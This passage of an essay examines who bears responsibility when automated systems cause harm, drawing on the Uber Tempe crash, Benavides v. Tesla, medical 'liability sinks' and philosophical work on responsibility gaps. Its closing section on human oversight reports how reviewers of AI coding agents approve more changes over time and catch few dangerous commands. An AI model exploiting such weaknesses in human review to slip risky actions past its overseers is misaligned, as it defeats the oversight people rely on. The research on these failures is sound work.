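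The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had sometimes seen people do this.

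The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If it was then too late to avoid a collision, the system would not brake at full force to lessen the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez did not need instruments to see the danger, because the street was lit and Herzberg was ahead of the car. The car's video shows that Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

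The board's report gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked the video it had of the remaining one. The board does not assign legal fault or blame, but listing the operator under "probable cause" and the company under "contributing" encourages readers to rank them in that order.

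In an interview published the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. She also had to pay restitution, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

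| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Air France 447, 2009 | Uber, Tempe, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, but a valve jammed open | Disconnected and stopped preventing stalls when it lost the airspeed | Detected the pedestrian but did not predict her path or brake in time |
| What the human could see and do | Misleading instruments; could leave the pumps running | A stall warning that stopped and restarted; could lower the nose | A clear view of the road; could brake or steer |
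| Failures of design and management | Poor control room; known clogging; hurried valve tests | Unclear display; inadequate training; slow warnings to airlines | Emergency braking switched off; one operator instead of two; few checks on operators |
| Legal consequences | Fine and criminal conviction for the company | Manslaughter convictions for both companies in 2026, with appeals announced | Endangerment conviction for the operator; no charges against Uber |

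### Doctors as liability sinks

Medical software often only recommends a treatment, and the doctor decides whether to follow it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, think that holding the doctor responsible for that decision overstates her control over it. They imagine a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor knows little about the data its developers used, so she may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She can overrule it, but its advice may already have made her doubt her own judgement. Under NHS England guidance, a health professional must nevertheless take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

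Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors will draw liability away from software, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They put less weight on public opinion than Elish does and more on the cost of going to court. To sue the developer under English product liability law, an injured patient has to identify a defect in the software and prove it, which requires expensive experts. Software appears not to count as a product under the relevant Act, which dates from 1987, unless it comes with hardware. Courts applying the Act assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates do not count, and the producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

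A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital, as her employer, is liable for her negligence and can afford to pay, but the patient must first show that the doctor was at fault. The doctor could try to recover a share of the damages from the developer, but she would face the same difficulties as the patient, and the developer's contract might exclude such claims. She therefore bears the finding of negligence, and the distress that goes with it, more often than she pays the damages. Lawton and colleagues warn that many doctors may refuse to accept the risk and switch the software off.

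They discuss several remedies. Developers and clinicians could share the risk through an insurance pool, an idea they take from Smith and Fotheringham. Lawmakers could extend product liability to software, as the EU did in a 2024 directive. Hospitals could also choose software that informs the decision instead of recommending one. For the diabetic patient, such software might predict blood test results and heart attack risk under each treatment, for the doctor and patient to discuss.

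Only the last remedy gives the doctor more control. It doesn't solve the whole problem, because she may be no better at spotting a wrong prediction than a wrong recommendation. Lawton and colleagues accept this and would leave defective information to reformed product liability law. Their argument is legal, and they do not count cases in which doctors have been held liable for an AI's mistake, so it is unclear how often this happens. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

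### Oversight as a reason to approve a flawed system

Elish and Lawton focus mainly on what happens to the supervisor after something goes wrong. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that her presence can do harm much earlier, by making a bad system acceptable. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

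Green argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies require. If he is right, the policies offer false reassurance. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or biased. The agency replies that an official will review every result. This weakens the objection, and the algorithm goes into use. The official then misses errors she was never likely to catch, and the harm looks like her failure. The agency's leaders chose the algorithm and the vendor built it, but both can point to her review as the safeguard.

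A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court shows how this reasoning can work. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such risk scores, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about their limits. The judge's discretion thus helped to justify a tool whose workings the judge could not examine.

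From 1 March 2018, Arizona required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain legal and safety conditions. It required no declaration for cars with someone inside, so Uber, whose cars had operators, submitted none, as the NTSB notes. The declaration would probably not have saved Herzberg, who died less than three weeks after the requirement began, because companies had 60 days to file it and the state did not check whether it was accurate. Still, with Vasquez in the car, Uber faced fewer questions about the car's safety.

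Systems-safety researchers, who study how whole organisations produce accidents, make a similar complaint about AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many current approaches to AI safety leave operators and users to detect risks, which shifts responsibility away from the people who design the overall system.

Green's argument is strongest when an agency would have abandoned the algorithm if it could not promise human review. If the agency would have used it anyway, removing the reviewer might only mean that nobody catches obvious mistakes. Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

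### How well the cases fit

Vasquez had little control over the car, but she had enough to be at fault if the NTSB is right that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. She also knew that her job was to watch the road. The board said she was streaming a television show, which would be no excuse. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at another phone, reading a messaging program that Uber employees used for work. That would partly excuse her if Uber expected operators to read messages while the car was moving.

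The NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Research on vigilance can help show how common such distraction is, but people can still be at fault for doing something common, such as speeding. Its predictability matters more in judging Uber than in judging her, because Uber left one person alone with a task that encourages inattention and seldom checked on her.

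The image of a crumple zone combines two separate mistakes: people may blame the supervisor more than she deserves, or the organisation less than it deserves. Letting one party off does not necessarily add to the other's blame. Vasquez's three years' probation is not obviously too harsh for carelessness that contributed to a death. If the sentence was fair, the injustice in Tempe was that Uber escaped prosecution, and a lighter sentence for Vasquez would not have corrected it.

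We also can't infer from Elish's cases how often supervisors take the blame, because she chose them to illustrate her idea. She includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software wrongly indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose, and the *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in a headline. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have been able to act. These conditions make her claim easier to test, and experiments on how people assign blame can test it better than a few famous accidents can.

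Tempe is the only one of these cases in which prosecutors convicted the operator and did not prosecute the company. French courts have recently convicted companies instead, and not only over Flight 447. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people, as Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger* reports. The crew had not switched on the anti-icing system and did not react properly when the engines slowed down. The court blamed Swiftair's negligent training, although a Spanish court had dismissed the case against the airline in 2016.

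These convictions show that a court can hold a company responsible even when the crew made mistakes, but neither crew survived to stand trial. A living pilot might have been prosecuted alongside the company, or instead of it. The verdicts also came 17 and 12 years after the crashes, too late to help a supervisor who loses her job and reputation in the first month.

### Whether naming makes it worse

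People can take the blame for an automated system without having been named to answer for it. Google's self-driving test cars had a surprising number of rear-end collisions for which other drivers were officially at fault. Elish suggests that the cars' unusual caution may have misled those drivers, who had never agreed to supervise the cars. On Flight 447, the captain was the pilot in command, but attention centred on the two junior pilots because they were at the controls when the trouble began.

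Being named can still make the supervisor's position worse, because it turns a general expectation into a specific duty, and a prosecutor can more easily prove a breach of a specific duty. At Vasquez's sentencing the prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence answered that putting her in the car without a second employee had made a collision only a matter of time. Her role was easier to explain in court than the decision to remove the second operator.

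The effect also depends on the legal protection that comes with being named. Britain's user-in-charge has immunity, and Germany's technical supervisor can point to the signals the vehicle was required to give her. The grocery company's form gives Parry no such protection. It doesn't mention that she watches six vehicles, so a reporter who obtained it would learn little more than whom to call.

The city could require the form to state how many vehicles each supervisor watches, how much warning the software gives, and who approved those arrangements. Had the form included this, an official might have questioned the arrangements before the service opened, and the first news reports would have named the operations manager as well as Parry. Parry would still have had only two seconds to stop vehicle five, but the company would have found it harder to claim that two seconds was enough.

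## The view that organisations should answer instead

Another response to the delivery accident is to put the grocery company's name on the form instead of Parry's. Supporters think that naming a supervisor draws attention to someone who had little say over the risk, while the company that set up the service keeps the savings. Some are philosophers who doubt there is a gap in responsibility, since plenty of people are responsible already. Others rely on accident law, which often makes businesses pay for harm even when nobody in the business deserves blame.

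### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He is concerned with answerability, and his argument runs as follows:

1. An obligation to guard against a harm does not disappear when the harm happens anyway. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, just as a parent who fails to take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow.
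2. Someone who causes such a harm would show disrespect for the victim if she dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with her.
3. The next best thing therefore includes answering to the victim, by explaining what she did and what care she took.
4. Many people contribute to a harm caused by AI, and each of them had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.
5. Many people are therefore answerable for it, even if none of them was at fault.

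Kiener takes the first step from the legal philosopher John Gardner and supports the next two with Bernard Williams's example of the lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement the driver made. Kiener presents his own view as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, not as a proof. It is a fairly good explanation. It would be cold of a passer-by to ignore the child's parents but worse of the driver, and the reason seems to be his part in the death.

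In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer for the whole crash. The size of each contribution may affect how strong the obligation is, or whom the victim should approach first, but someone who contributed only a little must still answer.

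Kiener's view fits engineers and managers better than it fits supervisors. Carol and Dan each did something that helped cause the crash, while Parry contributed by not pressing stop. Most mistakes a supervisor can make are omissions, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise for his view.

He accepts that abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody can in practice call dozens of engineers, testers, regulators and managers to account for one broken leg, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. His solution is for someone to volunteer. When he first defended the power to take answerability, he said it created a new responsibility. He now suggests that the volunteer was answerable all along, and that by coming forward she gives others permission to single her out. If he is right, a city that names Parry without her agreement chooses arbitrarily. A city could also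 ask the company to answer for everyone who works there, which is less arbitrary because the company had authority over them all. The pedestrian would still have to deal with two organisations, since the engineers work for the provider.

None of this gives a victim someone to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is missing and people need it, and he doubts that people would need blame once they had a fair practice of answering to one another. He allows blame if an inquiry finds fault. Some relatives of the people who died on Air France Flight 447 might disagree, because they pursued a conviction for years after investigators had explained the crash. But they may have wanted an explanation from Airbus and Air France.

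### Denying that technology creates a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates a distinctive responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) sorts such denials into two groups. Some appeal to accepted standards. They argue that if a diagnostic tool is right 97.5 per cent of the time and the medical profession tolerates that error rate, nobody has wronged the patients it misdiagnoses. Others trace responsibility back to whoever handed the task to the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, for example, holds that a hospital which uses software to allocate scarce resources by lottery is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board.

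Lang and colleagues reply that the appeal to standards assumes without proof that the profession's standards are morally good enough. Against tracing, they argue that causing a harm is not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that many people usually contribute to the outcome. They also find it strange that a human who works with a machine should take all the blame.

Tracing is more convincing when it leads to an organisation, because Parry's employer, not Parry, delegated the driving. The disagreement is also partly about which kind of responsibility is missing. Matthias could be right that nobody deserves blame for some harms even if the deniers are right that somebody is always answerable for them.

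### Giving up control and expecting to benefit

A fair rule for choosing among the many people responsible would make Kiener's dilemma easier to escape. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes one for cases where nobody seems responsible. Gong would assign the main responsibility to people who intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that caused the later loss of control, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong claims that, in theory, there is at least one such person in every apparent responsibility gap.

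Drunk driving is a familiar example of the condition about control. A drunk driver may be unable to stop at a junction, but he could have decided not to drink. In the delivery case, the operations manager gave up close supervision of each vehicle when she assigned six to one person, while Parry only worked under that arrangement.

The condition about benefit is harder to apply. The savings went to the company, and a manager on a fixed salary may have gained nothing. The company easily meets both conditions if it can count as a person with interests of its own. Otherwise, the people who benefited most are its owners, who may never have heard of the route. In other cases, such as when a charity sends a drone to search for flood victims, nobody may have expected a personal benefit. If the satisfaction the charity's staff expected from helping counted as a benefit, nearly everybody would meet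 the condition.

Benefiting from an automated system may be a better reason to make someone pay for the harm it causes than to hold her morally responsible for it. It seems fair that a company that keeps the savings from automation should also pay for the resulting injuries, whether or not anyone there deserves criticism.

### Employer, product and strict liability

An injured person can recover money from an organisation in several ways, which differ in how much the person must prove about the supervisor.

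Employer liability gives the victim a defendant with money, but he first has to show that an employee was negligent, and the employee nearest the accident is the obvious choice. The pedestrian would have to argue that Parry was negligent to win damages from the grocery company, much as a patient may have to argue that a doctor was negligent to win damages from the hospital. He could avoid this by arguing that the company itself was negligent in giving one person six vehicles to supervise.

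Product liability depends on a defect in the machine. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, describes the two tests that Florida courts use. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts must apply the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. For vehicle five, the dispute would be about whether the provider could reasonably have designed software that braked sooner for someone stepping out from behind a lorry.

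Under some strict liability rules, such as Germany's rule for vehicle keepers, the pedestrian would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and so would not need to criticise Parry. Kiener's reasons for rejecting strict criminal liability for a military commander have little force against such a rule, because paying damages carries less stigma than a war crimes conviction, and the company profits from the vehicles and can decide not to run them.

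### Who can prevent an injury most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave an economic reason for such rules in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If liability falls on the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply, that party has a reason to take the precautions that cost less than the injuries they would prevent.

The failure and detection rates from the hypothetical calculation about sanctions can also be used to compare precautions. Suppose each missed failure injures one person, and the provider could halve the number of failures with a software change costing 4 million, spread over 100,000 shifts among all its customers.

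| Precaution | Who can take it | Cost per shift | Injuries prevented in 10,000 shifts | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care, raising detection from 20% to 22% | Parry | 100 | 2 | 500,000 |
| A second supervisor, raising detection from 20% to 60% | The grocery company | 300 | 40 | 75,000 |
| Better software, halving the number of failures | The provider | 40 | 40 | 10,000 |

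How the options rank on cost depends on the figures. If extra care alone raised detection to 60 per cent, Parry could prevent an injury for 25,000, which is cheaper than hiring a second supervisor. If customers used the software for only 1,000 shifts, the change would cost 1 million per injury prevented. Still, organisations usually have the cheaper options because they decide on software, staffing and routes, while a supervisor can often change little except her own effort.

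An organisation can also usually pay the full compensation, whereas Parry might be able to pay the pedestrian only part of a large judgment. The company can buy insurance and recover the cost through its delivery charges. But it might instead hand the vehicles to a small contractor with few assets, which is a good reason to make insurance compulsory.

### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested whether a car maker should pay damages when the driver had admitted that he was responsible for watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed but required him to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that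 neither side materially disputed before the trial.

Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but did not warn him about them or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched itself off with only a visual alert. The car hit the Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely hurt.

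McGee testified that he knew he, not the car, had to react to stop signs, although he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Both sides accepted that a driver doing his job could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent it.

Tesla had more opportunity to prevent the crash in the preceding three months, when the car gave McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

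The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features it needed: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and set compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla's share was therefore about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains.

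The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Punitive damages require more than a defective design. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court told jurors that gross negligence meant conscious disregard for or indifference to other people's safety, and that they should consider what Tesla knew about the danger and how much money it had.

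In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. It objected that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable car from that year with all the features they wanted. That objection defends the braking system better than it defends the decision to let McGee keep using Autopilot, because Tesla had already written in its manual that Autopilot was for highways and had the record of his strikeouts. Tesla's argument about causation is stronger, because one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Chevrolet even without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

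Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, the appeal was still pending and Tesla was urging the court to throw out the judgment (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

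The appeal also concerns incentives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts of this kind an "innovation tax" that will lead manufacturers to abandon new safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products, as Curley reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Liability for failing to restrict a feature to suitable roads gives a company a reason to restrict it, but a very large and unpredictable award could discourage the company from offering the feature.

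### What the percentages show

McGee understood that he was in charge of the car and admitted straight after the crash that he had not been looking, but the jury still found Tesla one-third responsible. A company that has a supervisor sign for a system should therefore not assume that her signature will shift all the liability to her.

The split is hard to generalise from because a jury does not explain how it reached its percentages. This jury had to account for both McGee's control in the last few seconds and Tesla's control over the design in one pair of numbers. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

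The effect of a percentage also depends on who was injured. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, a finding that he was 67 per cent at fault would have left him with nothing in most US states, as Marquette Law School notes. Parry works remotely, so she is unlikely to be injured by a vehicle she supervises. If a jury assigned her 67 per cent of the fault for the pedestrian's injury, the grocery company, which is the provider's customer, would normally owe that share as her employer. The provider would therefore have a financial reason to blame Parry.

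Even in *Benavides*, the amount Tesla owes is not proportional to its share of the fault. It owes more than the plaintiffs' entire compensatory damages, because the punitive award comes on top of its share. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, which would be about $128 million. If the cap were instead based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded, and would not reduce them.

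Percentages are better suited to dividing money than to dividing answerability, which Kiener treats as something a person either has or lacks. A partial explanation would be of little use to the victims' families.

### Objections to stopping at the organisation

One objection is that a penalty on a company may not reach the people who made the decision. Hanson Bridgett cites estimates that Tesla was worth about $1 trillion in August 2025, so a $200 million penalty was about 0.02 per cent of its value. Shareholders bear that cost, and the managers who decided where Autopilot would work may not notice it. The maximum fine for Airbus and Air France was smaller still. A larger penalty would give shareholders more reason to replace careless managers, but those managers may have left before a court rules. This is one reason British regulators hold senior managers in finance personally accountable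 as well as fining firms.

Diffusion of responsibility can also happen inside an organisation. The safety team and the operations manager might each assume that the other had checked the staffing. Strict liability would make the company pay for the result, but it would not assign the checking to anyone. The company would have to do that, and it might well name someone. Liability for the organisation can therefore be combined with naming an individual inside it.

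Victims may also want to hear from a person. Kiener argues that even if the child's family already knows the lorry driver took care, they are entitled to hear it from him. A company's lawyers are a poor substitute and have reasons to reveal as little as possible. In October 2025, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to the news site Electrek.

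*Benavides* also shows that having a person who answers may not be enough. The driver, McGee, admitted his mistake and settled with the plaintiffs, but they continued their case against Tesla for years. They may have wanted to expose what Tesla had done, or needed more money than McGee could pay. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, which suggests that compensation mattered to the plaintiffs but does not show that it was all they wanted.

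### Sharing responsibility

Lang and colleagues propose dividing the work of answering between organisations and individuals. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. Software with a better record than his own classifies it as benign with high confidence, so he does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. The software is a "black box", meaning that even its developers cannot explain how it reaches a particular diagnosis. Lang and colleagues think this leaves four gaps in responsibility, and that the people and organisations involved should fill them by voluntarily taking responsibility, an approach they call "shared responsibilization".

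| Gap | Who should take it on | Equivalent in the delivery case |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating where the system will make errors | Developers and their company | The provider tests the braking near parked lorries |
| Explaining the system's recommendations | The hospital and its staff | The grocery company explains what the vehicle did |
| Accounting for harm afterwards | The hospital and its staff | The grocery company apologises and compensates the pedestrian |
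| Preventing a repetition | Developers and their company | The provider changes the software |

They describe taking on a responsibility gap as "forced supererogation", an idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Doing it is especially praiseworthy, and refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. They think refusing is wrong because the developers and the hospital chose to use the software knowing that it would make errors nobody could explain. But that reason seems to justify blame as well. If a hospital knowingly accepts such a risk and then refuses to help the patient's family, people could fairly blame it for the refusal, even if nobody was to blame for the misdiagnosis.

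Taking responsibility also does not explain why a system made an error. In the apology that Lang and colleagues suggest, the radiologist tells the patient that he is sorry and that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes. This explains his decision, but neither of them learns why the software called the tumour benign. The developers can retrain the software to make it more accurate overall, but they cannot be sure that this will correct the error that harmed this patient.

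The arrangement is still fairer than leaving the radiologist to answer for everything. Lang and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for self-driving cars as for medicine, but suggest that it might work where organisational structures are clear, as in the armed forces. A private motorist like McGee has no such structure around him. The delivery service is more like a hospital, because a provider supplies the system, a deployer runs it and employees supervise it under a contract. The two companies could divide the four tasks before the service opened. The city could make that a condition of approving the route, so that the pedestrian would not have to rely on volunteers.

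## How much control a supervisor has

Even if the grocery company and its provider divided the testing, explaining, compensating and repairing between them, Parry would still be watching six vehicles at once. How much control she has over them is largely a factual question. Psychologists have studied versions of it since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. More recent studies look at drivers who take over from automated cars and at people who approve the work of AI systems.

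### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. One, which also appears in Elish's explanation of crumple zones, is that designers who consider people unreliable still leave them the tasks that were too hard to automate. An operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice and knows less about the state of the process than someone who has been running it by hand. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person supervising it cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

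Watching for rare events is also hard. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing more double steps, although they had nothing else to do. Parry's quiet shifts become more like Mackworth's experiment as the delivery vehicles work better.

Alerts are the usual remedy, since they spare the supervisor from watching everything. But people who have alerts tend to stop looking for what the alerts miss, which is called automation bias by omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Students with no automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of events, while those with an aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it had failed to announce. Parry is exposed to this bias whenever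 a vehicle misjudges a pedestrian without raising an alert.

### Taking over in time

Even a supervisor who notices an alert may not have time to act on it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, some involving much more urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again.

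Parry only had to press stop, which is quicker than taking the wheel. If vehicle five was travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, it would have covered about 17 metres in the two seconds between the alert and the impact, and it would have needed about 6 metres to stop with hard braking. That leaves 11 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for her to notice the alert, understand it and press the button, and for the signal to reach the vehicle. Someone already looking at vehicle five with a hand on the button might have managed it, but Parry was freeing vehicle two at the time.

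The spread in these results matters as much as the average, because many supervisors will take over too late if a company allows them only the average takeover time.

### Checking a machine's work

People who review AI output usually have more than two seconds to do it, but they still miss many of its errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

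*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) argues that even an attentive doctor would struggle to supervise a diagnostic system. A hospital buys such a system because it can draw conclusions that doctors cannot. When a doctor disagrees with it, she cannot tell whether it has made an error or detected something she missed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments offers some support. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and the losses came mainly where the AI alone outperformed people alone.

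A system that is better than a doctor on average can still be worse in a particular case, especially if the doctor has information the system lacks. For example, a patient may have told her about an allergy that is not in the records. A reviewer's potential contribution therefore depends less on her general ability than on whether she has such information.

Reviewers also change with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed software changes written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by humans declined over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

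Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure code quality, so the agents may have improved instead. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on.

Planting known errors avoids this problem. The software blog Hyrax reports a test in which people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received requests to approve dangerous commands. They stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of all requests to run commands in ordinary use, though the company adds that most of these are probably safe and routine.

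Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it was using its data to justify letting software screen the commands instead of the user. The exact figures may not carry over to other tools or reviewers. But the decline within a session fits what Mackworth found, and even a catch rate three times the reported 13.6 per cent would be a poor safeguard.

### Control by the supervisor and control of the system

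Meaningful human control is a standard philosophers have proposed for the whole arrangement of people and machines, and it has two conditions, tracking and tracing. As Baum and colleagues explain it, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Some reasons are close to the action, such as Parry's wish to stop vehicle five now. Others are more distant, such as a city's policy that deliveries must not endanger pedestrians. A vehicle could stop every time the button is pressed and still fail to track the policy, for instance by passing parked lorries too fast for anyone to press the button in time.

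The tracing condition can be satisfied by anyone involved in designing or operating the system who understands it and is fit to answer for it, not only by the named supervisor. The delivery service might satisfy the condition because of an engineer at the provider, even if Parry understood very little. A company therefore cannot prove that its supervisor has control by proving that the system is under meaningful human control. The standard also does not specify whose reasons should count, so the grocery company's wish to save on wages could count.

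Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask about the supervisor herself. They hold that her oversight is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects enough to reduce the risk. A broken stop button gives her none.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a suitable response.
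- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which means being alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the other interests involved.

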